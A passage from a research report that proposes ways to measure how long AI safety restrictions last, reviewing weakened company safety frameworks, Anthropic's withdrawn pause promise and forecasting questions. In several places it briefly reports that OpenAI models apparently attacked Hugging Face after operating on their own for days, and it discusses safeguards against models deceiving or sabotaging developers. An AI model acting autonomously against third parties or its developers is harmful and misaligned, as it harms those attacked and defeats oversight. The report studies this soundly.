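- *b*₄ is the effect of a change of power. If it is 0.7, a change of power doubles the hazard at every level of cost and enforcement.

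The table shows the yearly hazards if *h*₀ is 2%, *b*₁ is 0.5, *b*₂ is −0.3 and *b*₃ is −0.4, with no change of power.

| Cost step | Weak enforcer | Strong enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 2.2% |

The most costly restrictions have more than seven times the hazard of the least costly under a weak enforcer, but about one and a half times under a strong one. Real results would be less clear-cut, partly because governments do not assign strong enforcers at random.

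Kroszner and Strahan warn that politicians' views may simply reflect the economic interests of the people they represent. If a costly ban makes voters angry enough to elect its opponents, who then repeal it, cost caused the repeal through the election, but a regression that includes *T* will attribute some of that effect to politics. The study should publish *b*₁ with and without *T*, since the true effect of cost may lie between the two.

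A new majority may also choose which restrictions to drop based on their cost. Ragusa describes parties returning to power with a backlog of laws to reverse, and they cannot reverse them all. If they start with the costliest, cost explains which restrictions are repealed, even though elections explain when. Adding a *C* × *T* term would test this, because its coefficient would be positive if parties choose this way.

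A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten lapses per coefficient, so this regression would need at least 40, and reliable estimates of an interaction such as *b*₃ usually require far more. The nuclear record has six repeals, whereas Carpenter and Lewis had 227 terminations for 13 coefficients.

Random mistakes in the cost scores tend to pull *b*₁ towards zero, so a small estimate could mean that cost has little effect or that coders measured it badly. The study should state beforehand what result would count against the graded version. For example, it could treat that version as refuted if the coders agreed well on cost and the 95% range for exp(*b*₁) lies entirely below 1.1.

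### The reasons people give

The reasons legislators give for repealing a restriction may not be their real ones. Ragusa regards such statements as "cheap talk" that hides partisan motives, and says he and Birkhead found little evidence of repeal as genuine problem-solving. In 1995, for example, Republican leaders said they were abolishing the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, to save money. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented the office for moving into areas such as health care. They add that politicians present almost every attempt to close an agency as cost-cutting, yet agencies were less likely to close when the deficit was large.

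Company statements deserve the same caution. A company that drops a safeguard because it was losing customers may prefer to say that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

Stated reasons are still worth coding, but they should not be used to score usefulness cost. For each repeal, the coder should copy the exact words and record who said them, when, and whether that was before or after the decision. The codebook can sort the reasons into lost usefulness, competition from unrestricted rivals, lower danger, a substitute, legal tidying and change of policy, with more than one allowed. An internal memo written before the decision is better evidence than a press release written after it. A statement that embarrasses the speaker, such as a regulator's admission that it gave way to industry, is also better evidence than such a press release.

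Stated reasons for repeal are more informative when the study also codes them for failed attempts. Suppose sponsors cite lost usefulness in 24 of 30 successful repeal bills and 72 of 90 unsuccessful ones. Both shares are 80%, so the reason does not help explain why some bills passed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran made a similar comparison using the short notes that maintainers attach to each change. Terms such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the notes on added exclusions that they could match, but in 3.0% of those on revisions that neither added nor removed an exclusion. The other 69% of notes on added exclusions may have been too brief to give a reason.

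The coder should also check whether the condition cited as a reason for repeal had changed. New Jersey's repeal act cites load growth, which the coder can compare with the state's demand figures and with growth in the states that kept their bans. If a sponsor instead cites a cost that had been the same for thirty years, something else must explain the timing of the repeal.

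## What has happened to AI restrictions so far?

AI restrictions are too recent for a survival curve like the one for nuclear plants. Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, so even the oldest is only three years old. Governments have delayed or dropped AI rules, including the EU's high-risk duties and the Commerce Department's 18-day order to Anthropic. But the companies' frameworks have the fullest record, because the old versions still exist and a researcher has compared them commitment by commitment.

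### Twelve safety frameworks

Zhu's *Silent Revision* collects the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that have published one. It includes 43 versions and re-uploaded files, nine related documents, and each company's own account of its changes. Nine of the files replaced an earlier one without a new version number. Most of those edits were trivial, but in one, Meta deleted a few words from its statement of scope, so its framework no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones.

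Seven of the developers have issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, looked for each older commitment in the newer text, and gave it one of six codes.

| Code | Meaning | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | No material change | about 229 |
| Strengthened | Binds more in some respect and less in none | 77 |
| Weakened | Binds less in some respect | 222, including removals |
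| Removed | No counterpart in the new version | included above |
| Relocated | Survives only in another document or as a recommendation | 8 |
| Added | New commitment with no earlier counterpart | 173 |

Zhu reports 306 material changes to existing commitments, though his table adds up to 307. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. Nine of the 12 revisions loosened more commitments than they tightened.

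Language models did all the reliability checks, and no person except Zhu coded the documents. The models' codes mostly support his result. On a sample of 50 commitments, 78% and 77% of changes weakened a commitment according to two other Claude models, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. When fresh copies of the original model recoded the 249 disputed commitments without seeing his answers, they chose the same code as Zhu, out of six, 83% of the time. Zhu counts a mixed change as a weakening, and leaving out the 54 mixed changes lowers the 75% to 70%.

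### What the 75% leaves out

The 75% figure covers only commitments that changed. Of the roughly 536 existing commitments that Zhu traced through revisions, companies loosened 43%, tightened 14% and left 43% unchanged. They also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

Even the 43% is probably too high for a typical revision. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its small revisions, and Zhu left those out of the 12 pairs because readers can already see every change. He traced one of them separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that Anthropic kept 56 of the 60 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one. If Anthropic's five untraced revisions were similar, the share of commitments loosened per revision would fall from 43% to about 28%.

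The 43% is also not a yearly rate, because the time between versions varies. Two of xAI's versions are ten days apart, while Naver's are two years apart. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have never issued a second version, so the calculation omits their commitments, which remain unchanged on paper. A study that counts only periods ending in a revision will make commitments look less durable than they are, just as a list of only repealed laws makes laws look less durable.

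The lapse rate depends even more on how a lapse is defined. Zhu counts 361 existing commitments across the eight revisions that companies explained in public. Companies weakened 148 of these commitments, removed 31 and relocated eight. The strict definition counts all three changes as lapses and gives a rate of 52%, while the lenient one counts only removals and gives 9%.

All these figures give every commitment equal weight. Microsoft's change from promising a discussion of its framework every six months to every twelve counts as one weakening, and so does Meta's change in its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Many of the commitments concern committees or reports rather than what a company may build or release, so they are not restrictions in the sense used here. Zhu did not code usefulness cost, so his data cannot show whether companies loosened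 the costly commitments more often. Blind coders could add cost scores to his published coding sheet.

A count of lapses based on companies' own announcements could miss many of them. In the study, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings if a vague mention does not count as disclosure. If it does count, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance.

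### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known change in Zhu's data is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version set out capability levels and the safeguards for each, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little about AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. It cited a RAND report that calls the strictest security standard "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions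 to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave stronger evidence of usefulness pressure. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but his account shows that pressure can act on the measurement that triggers a rule even when the rule itself stays the same.

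Anthropic had never had to pause under the policy. It wrote that the safeguards in use so far had come at "reasonable costs", and that it was changing the policy before reaching the higher levels. A coder who scored only the current cost would record that a low-cost restriction lapsed, even though the company was worried about the cost of a future pause. For promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y", the codebook needs a second cost field for the loss if the condition is met.

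Under the strict definition, Anthropic's promise to pause lapsed after 13 months, not the 29 that news coverage suggests. Zhu found that version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, had already replaced the promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic did not mention this in its list of changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a second loosening in version 2.0. The original policy let Anthropic relax its limits only in an "extreme emergency", but version 2.0 let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

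In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, so Zhu codes the change as a weakening. The lenient definition would therefore count the promise as having survived, which few people who relied on it would accept. A sensible extra rule is to code a promise as withdrawn if its remaining condition is not met on the day of the change. Under that rule, "withdrawn" is the better code, because Anthropic was probably not clearly ahead in February 2026. OpenAI had released a strong new coding model earlier that month.

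People also disagree about how binding the promise ever was. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Coders should score obligation from the policy's text and record such statements separately.

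Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It gave up future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, which became a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, partly because a report admitting high risk would cause much less alarm than a pause. They came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

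### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its voluntary policy. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, says the framework's legally binding promises are vague and much thinner than the detailed ones in the voluntary policy, which have no legal force. The framework sets out tiers of risk, she says, but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

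If she is right, the pause commitment never gained a stronger enforcer, even though SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped it.

The compliance framework has changed too. Its changelog lists three revisions by July 2026, including new risk tiers in March and a new threshold for automated AI research in June. Zhu could not check these entries, because Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document.

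### Rules that companies read narrowly

A company can also loosen a rule without changing its text. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking either its framework or SB 53, California's AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

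OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it intended to require the safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

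If OpenAI's reading is correct, the rule is still in force unchanged. If the critics are correct, the rule weakened in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped applying it to some of the models it covers. The coder should mark the case as disputed and calculate the lapse rate under both readings. California could take the question to court, but the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

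The autonomy condition became harder to rely on in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after reportedly operating on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now.

xAI interpreted its honesty threshold of August 2025 narrowly at first, by exempting a coding model, and later rewrote it. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit of 50%. On 30 June 2026, Zhu found, xAI replaced the number with a general statement that it decides whether each risk is acceptable. It published no explanation of the change.

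The numerical limit therefore lasted ten months on paper, but xAI exempted coding models within a week. The study should record both dates. The new wording still requires xAI to judge the risk, so the change counts as a weakening, but outsiders can no longer use a test to show that xAI has broken its rule.

### Pause promises at other companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. Those four and xAI are the only companies of the nine in the index with a published framework. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered.

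The institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns, and quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The reviewers also knew which company they were grading. Their grades may reflect these views, but anyone can check the finding about pause promises against the documents.

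Besides Meta's change to "Deploy with mitigations", Zhu found that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, also from 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Such clauses make one company's restriction depend on other companies, so several restrictions could weaken together after a single release. A study should treat these restrictions as a cluster, like the state laws that share wording about nuclear waste.

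The index describes a second group of lapses, which concern military use of AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned such use, but between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually reversed course and sought defence work. Anthropic kept two limits on what the military could do with its models.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked Anthropic to remove its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

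Anthropic challenged both decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court found in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter.

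Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

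The two limits are still in force, and keeping them has been expensive. Anthropic estimated during a lawsuit that the exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The case is still a clear counterexample, at least over about ten months, to the idea that a company will drop any safeguard once a large enough customer objects.

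The limits are also narrow. According to the index, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know how the military had used Claude in connection with a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He maintained that the use did not break the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had already given up its general ban, which is harder to keep than a restriction that permits most of what a customer wants.

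This dispute also shows a gap in the coding scheme, which records who can punish a company for breaking a restriction but not who can punish it for keeping one. The appeals court counted the limits built into Claude as evidence that Anthropic was a risk. If its ruling stands, other companies that sell to the military may have more to lose by keeping such limits, so the codebook should have a field for this kind of penalty.

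### Safeguards and pauses that held

Anthropic has also kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025, including its safety classifiers. Version 3.0 of its policy commits the company to maintaining this level of protection whatever its competitors do. Moonshot has kept its training filter so far, but the filter is only a few weeks old.

OpenAI says in its framework that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, several experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

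In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the work met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

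These pauses delayed OpenAI in a fierce race. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet the company's safety standards slowed its releases. But OpenAI never formally classified Astra as Critical, and it chose which work to stop. It has since released Astra models. If they met the security requirements first, the pause ended as planned rather than lapsing.

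OpenAI may still change its underlying promise to halt, because it is rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Under the earlier assumptions about the value of a request and the cost of its computing, this reduces the net benefit by 5%, which is step 2 on the cost scale.

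### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up with the White House, though nobody could penalise them for breaking these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

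The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company received a full score. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own. The low security score therefore does not show that companies neglect their most expensive promises, though they may.

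Most of these commitments also require companies to take actions, such as funding research or offering rewards for finding bugs, rather than limit what they may do with a useful technology. Companies might have done much of this anyway. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their results show how many promises had visible evidence behind them at the end of 2024, but not how long companies kept them.

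### Six cases coded

The table applies the coding scheme to six of the restrictions above. The cost scores use the five-step scale and are rough.

| Restriction | Cost step | Enforcer | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | 1 until triggered, then 5 | Anthropic | Weakened October 2024, withdrawn February 2026 |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards for High-risk cyber models | 2 | OpenAI; possibly California | Disputed: in force, or weakened February 2026 |
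| xAI's honesty threshold | 5 for a model that fails | xAI; possibly California from 2026 | Weakened June 2026, or August 2025 for coding models |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | 2 to 3 | Anthropic | In force |
| Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards | 2, later 1 | Anthropic | In force |
| OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level | 1 until triggered, then 5 | OpenAI; possibly California | In force, but OpenAI is rewriting it |

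A pause scores 5 because it removes all the benefit of the affected model while it lasts. The score for the military limits is based on a loss of perhaps $2 billion, compared with Anthropic's revenue of nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, and is adjusted because lost revenue overstates lost profit. The score for OpenAI's misalignment safeguards is based on the assumption that they would cost about as much as its new monitoring.

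Three of the six restrictions are in force, but that share may not hold for AI restrictions in general. The six are prominent cases that reporters, watchdogs or courts examined closely enough to leave good evidence. A promise that a company quietly keeps or deletes rarely gets that attention. The search for cases also deliberately included restrictions that had held, so a different search could have filled the table with one restriction still in force, or five.

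The table also cannot show whether cost or enforcement affects how long a restriction lasts. The costs were scored after the outcomes were known, and the company can end the restriction itself in every row, so there are no cases with stronger enforcement to compare. To obtain a rate, a researcher could take the first version of each of the twelve frameworks, select every commitment that limits what the company may train or release, and follow them all to the same date.

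## Which current AI safeguards can be forecast, and how is each question worded?

A study of past restrictions should hide the outcomes from the people who score usefulness cost, but those people will already know how famous cases ended. The outcome of a safeguard still in force is unknown, so a researcher can score its usefulness cost and its enforcer today, publish the scores and wait. If costly safeguards then lapse more often than low-cost ones, hindsight bias cannot be the reason. Forecasts also test whether people can tell in advance which safeguards will lapse, which can't be tested with the historical record. But a question with a 2027 deadline covers only about a year of a safeguard's life.

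### A prediction from July 2024

In an early forecast quoted by Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht claimed that AI companies' safety frameworks, which they called responsible scaling policies (RSPs), would "easily be discarded" as soon as they became inconvenient if left "on their own". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who fund multibillion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company founded to make AI safe would have to act like any other profit-seeking firm. There were reasons to doubt this in 2024, since a company that drops a public promise may lose the trust of its staff and customers and may be sued for deceptive advertising.

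Events have mostly supported Hermle and Leicht's argument. Nineteen months later, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company fits their reasoning.

But whether the prediction came true depends on what "discarded" means. The table gives a verdict on each of four readings, as of the end of July 2026, for the three best-known frameworks of 2024 (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's).

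| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one company scraps its whole framework | False |
| At least one company withdraws its promise to pause | True |
| All three weaken or withdraw such a promise | True |
| All three withdraw it entirely | False |

The prediction also had no date. If a framework survives, anyone defending the prediction can reply that the framework is not inconvenient yet, just as Barnett and his co-founders could say that cloning needs another generation. The prediction had no probability either, so someone who was 60% sure and someone who was 99% sure could have written the same sentence. A defender could also point to the words "on their own", because California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026.

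Anyone could have checked a version such as "There is an 80% probability that, by 31 July 2026, at least one of these three companies will publish a framework that no longer requires it to pause when its safeguards are not ready."

### Drawing safeguards at random

The researcher should list all current safeguards and choose at random which ones to ask about. Choosing safeguards already in the news would produce a high lapse rate, for the same reason that a list of remembered failures does. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level would be on most people's list because the company is rewriting its framework.

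The commitments in the latest safety frameworks make a good first list of safeguards to forecast. Zhu has published the text of every version he could retrieve, along with a rule for identifying commitments. A sentence counts if the company is its subject and it states what the company will do, may do or already does as a practice. Conditional promises count, but descriptions of a danger and reports of past tests do not. The researcher then keeps only commitments that limit what the company may train, release or allow. This would exclude Microsoft's promise to discuss its framework every twelve months.

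The list has to be current. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, covers the same twelve developers as Zhu's collection, but it lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while Zhu's goes up to version 3.4. Anyone who used the older version could ask whether Anthropic will drop a promise it has already dropped. An older METR index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still lists NVIDIA among the companies that had agreed to publish a framework but had not.

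AI laws in force make up a second list. Many organisations track these laws. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, a catalogue of the trackers, finds that most stop at state level, with little coverage of city rules, and that more of them list passed laws than follow enforcement. Trackers are therefore useful for finding laws, but the researcher should confirm each law in the official statute book.

Both lists miss safeguards that a company simply announces when it launches a model, such as Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from its training data. Moonshot is not among the twelve developers with a framework. A third list, drawn from launch announcements, would cover such cases.

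Next, the researcher sorts the safeguards into four groups by whether their cost is low (steps 1 and 2) or high (steps 3 to 5) and whether the company can end them alone or a government has to act. She draws the same number of safeguards from each group. The figures below are invented.

| Group | On the list | Drawn | Lapsed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, company can end it | 160 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
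| High cost, company can end it | 40 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Low cost, government must act | 80 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| High cost, government must act | 20 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

A simple random draw of 40 from the full list of 300 would include only two or three from the last group, too few to learn anything about costly laws. Because the sample instead takes equal numbers from each group, its raw lapse rate of ten in 40, or 25%, does not represent the full list. Weighting each group's rate by its size gives 64 expected lapses in 300, or 21%.

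Long documents also skew the sample. By Zhu's counts, Meta's current framework has roughly 100 commitments and Microsoft's has fewer than 50, so a draw from all commitments would pick Meta about twice as often as Microsoft. The researcher can instead draw a company first and then one of its clauses, as long as she records each clause's chance of selection and uses it in the weights.

She should also make sure that nobody can keep repeating the draw until it gives a convenient result. One way is to publish the numbered list first and announce which lottery's winning numbers, drawn the following week, will seed the random number generator.

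### The parts of a question

A forecast question needs the exact text of the safeguard and an archived copy, because companies replace files at the same web address without changing the version number. Zhu stores each document with its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so two people whose files have the same hash can be sure they are reading the same text.

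The second part is a deadline, with a time zone. The third is the event that counts as a lapse. Strict and lenient definitions of a lapse often give different answers, so it is best to write a separate question for each. The fourth is the source used to resolve the question, plus a backup in case that source disappears.

The remaining parts cover changes unrelated to usefulness. For example, ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial service that monitors companies' legal documents, recorded that xAI had renamed its terms of service "SpaceXSI". A carelessly worded question about "xAI's policy" could resolve as a lapse because no document has that name any more.

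The following rules apply to all eight questions below.

- Each question opens on 15 December 2026 and uses the text in force that day. It closes at the end of its last day, in Coordinated Universal Time. If the safeguard lapsed before the opening, the question is void, meaning that nobody scores it.
- "Yes" means that the safeguard has lapsed under the strict definition, even if the enforcer later restores it.
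- Renaming, renumbering or moving a text changes nothing if it binds as much as before. A clause that moves into a list of recommendations has lapsed.
- If another company takes over the developer, the question follows the safeguard to the new owner. If the developer closes or stops making the kind of model in question, the question is void. It is also void if a court strikes the safeguard down before any lapse.
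- Two people compare the old text with the new one, and a third settles any disagreement. They wait 45 days after the deadline, because SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a changed framework.

### Eight questions

These eight safeguards show how to word questions for each of the four groups. They are not a random sample, so their results should not be pooled into a lapse rate. The cost steps are rough, and for conditional promises they show the cost once the condition is met.

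| | Safeguard | Cost step | Who can end it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York's pause on large data centres | 3 | Governor or legislature | In force in August 2026 |
| 2 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | 2 | EU legislators | Adopted, due to start December 2027 |
| 3 | EU ban on "nudification" apps | 5 | EU legislators | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| 4 | SB 53's framework duty | 1 | California or Congress | In force since 1 January 2026 |
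| 5 | Anthropic's promise to delay if clearly ahead | 5 | Anthropic | In force |
| 6 | Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards | 1 | Anthropic | In force |
| 7 | Meta's limit on releasing high-risk models | 4 | Meta | In force |
| 8 | Moonshot's filter on cyberattack material | 3 | Moonshot | Applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro |

> **Question 1.** Before 14 July 2027, will New York rescind, suspend or narrow Executive Order 62, its pause on discretionary environmental permits for large data centres? A higher power threshold or a new exemption counts as narrowing. An end under the order's own terms does not count, nor does a replacement that is at least as strict. The answer will be based on the governor's published orders and the state's session laws.

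Governor Kathy Hochul signed the order on 14 July 2026. According to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, both chambers of the legislature had passed a broader bill in June that would have paused permits for data centres above 20 megawatts. Hochul did not sign the bill and instead issued the order, which has a threshold of 50 megawatts. If the bill or something similar replaced the order, the pause would become stricter, so the answer would be No.

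The two published summaries of the order differ in ways that could decide the question. WilmerHale describes a one-year pause for data centres above 50 megawatts. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, write that it covers those drawing 50 megawatts or more and "could last up to one year". An end in March 2027 would be an expiry as planned if the order lets the state lift the pause as soon as it finishes its study of data centres' effects, but a lapse if the order sets a fixed year. The archived copy must therefore be the order itself.

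WilmerHale reports that Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, when a developer sued for $100 million and argued that Texas counties generally lack the power to zone land. No court had ruled, so this is coded as "withdrawn" rather than "struck down". The same code would apply in New York if the governor gave way to a lawsuit before judgment.

> **Question 2.** On 2 December 2027, will at least one category of stand-alone high-risk AI system be free of the duties due to start that day, because the EU has postponed or repealed them? Only an amendment that has taken effect by then counts. The question resolves based on the Official Journal of the European Union.

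A proposal from the European Commission or a deal between negotiators is not enough. Systems that the current text already exempts because they were on the market earlier do not count. The first postponement took effect only six days before the old starting date, so this question may stay open until the last week. A lenient version would cover only repeal, and comparing forecasts for the two versions would show whether forecasters expect delay or abandonment.

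> **Question 3.** By 31 December 2028, will the EU repeal, suspend or narrow its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent? The answer will be taken from the EU's Official Journal.

For an app that does nothing else, the ban removes all the value, which puts it at step 5. But the market is small, and few politicians would want to defend it. Most forecasters will probably give a very low probability to the ban ending. The question is still worth asking, because the universal version of the claim implies that even a ban like this must eventually end, and because a random draw would include many questions with equally obvious answers.

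> **Question 4.** By 31 December 2027, will a state or federal law repeal, suspend or weaken the requirement in California's SB 53 that large AI developers publish and follow a safety framework? A federal law that overrides SB 53 does not count if it imposes a duty at least as strict. The answer depends on the text of California and federal statutes.

An act of Congress is probably the most likely way for this question to resolve Yes. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. A recommendation or a lawsuit does not change the answer by itself. If companies weaken their own frameworks while the duty remains in force, the answer is still No, so the list also needs questions about individual clauses.

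> **Question 5.** By 31 December 2027, will Anthropic publish a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removes or weakens the promise to delay a highly capable model when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors? The question resolves according to the policy's text.

In version 3.0 the promise reads, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", where "this" refers to a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, so the researcher must archive the text of the version in force on the opening day. The answer would be Yes if Anthropic changed "will" to "may". If Anthropic announced that it was no longer ahead, the promise would stop binding it, but the answer would be No because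 the text would not have changed. The researcher should record such an announcement in a separate field.

> **Question 6.** By 31 December 2027, will Anthropic publish a version of the same policy that removes or weakens its commitment to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its competitors do? The question resolves based on the policy's text.

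Questions 5 and 6 are a matched pair with the same company, document, enforcer and deadline. The first promise could require Anthropic to give up all the benefit of a model, while the second now requires it to give up very little. Under the graded version of the claim, the first is therefore more likely to lapse. One pair is weak evidence, but researchers could write a similar pair for every framework that contains both kinds of promise.

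> **Question 7.** By 31 December 2027, will Meta publish a framework that requires weaker evidence about safeguards than the current version does before Meta can release a model that tests as high-risk? The question resolves on the framework's text, and a replacement file counts even if Meta doesn't give it a new version number.

In its current framework, Meta says of such a model that "we will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The last part of the question is there because of a change to an earlier version of this clause. Zhu found that in March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number, and that the trigger for its promise not to release changed from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

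> **Question 8.** Will Moonshot release its next major model without stating, within 60 days of release, that it removed cyberattack material from the training data? The next major model is the first with a version number above K3.1 that Moonshot presents as its most capable. If Moonshot releases no such model by 31 December 2027, the question is void. The answer will be based on Moonshot's own launch documents.

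This question is about a statement because nobody outside Moonshot can see the training data. A high score on a hacking test would not show that the filter had been left out, because a stronger model could outscore the unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro even with the filter in place. The study should report this result separately from those on written commitments, because the question covers a practice. Unless Moonshot commits to filtering future models, it would break no rule by leaving out the filter next time.

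### Records that can settle a question

Most changes to framework commitments do not appear clearly in companies' own summaries of their changes, so the people who resolve a question have to compare the texts themselves. To make that possible, someone has to keep a copy of each version.

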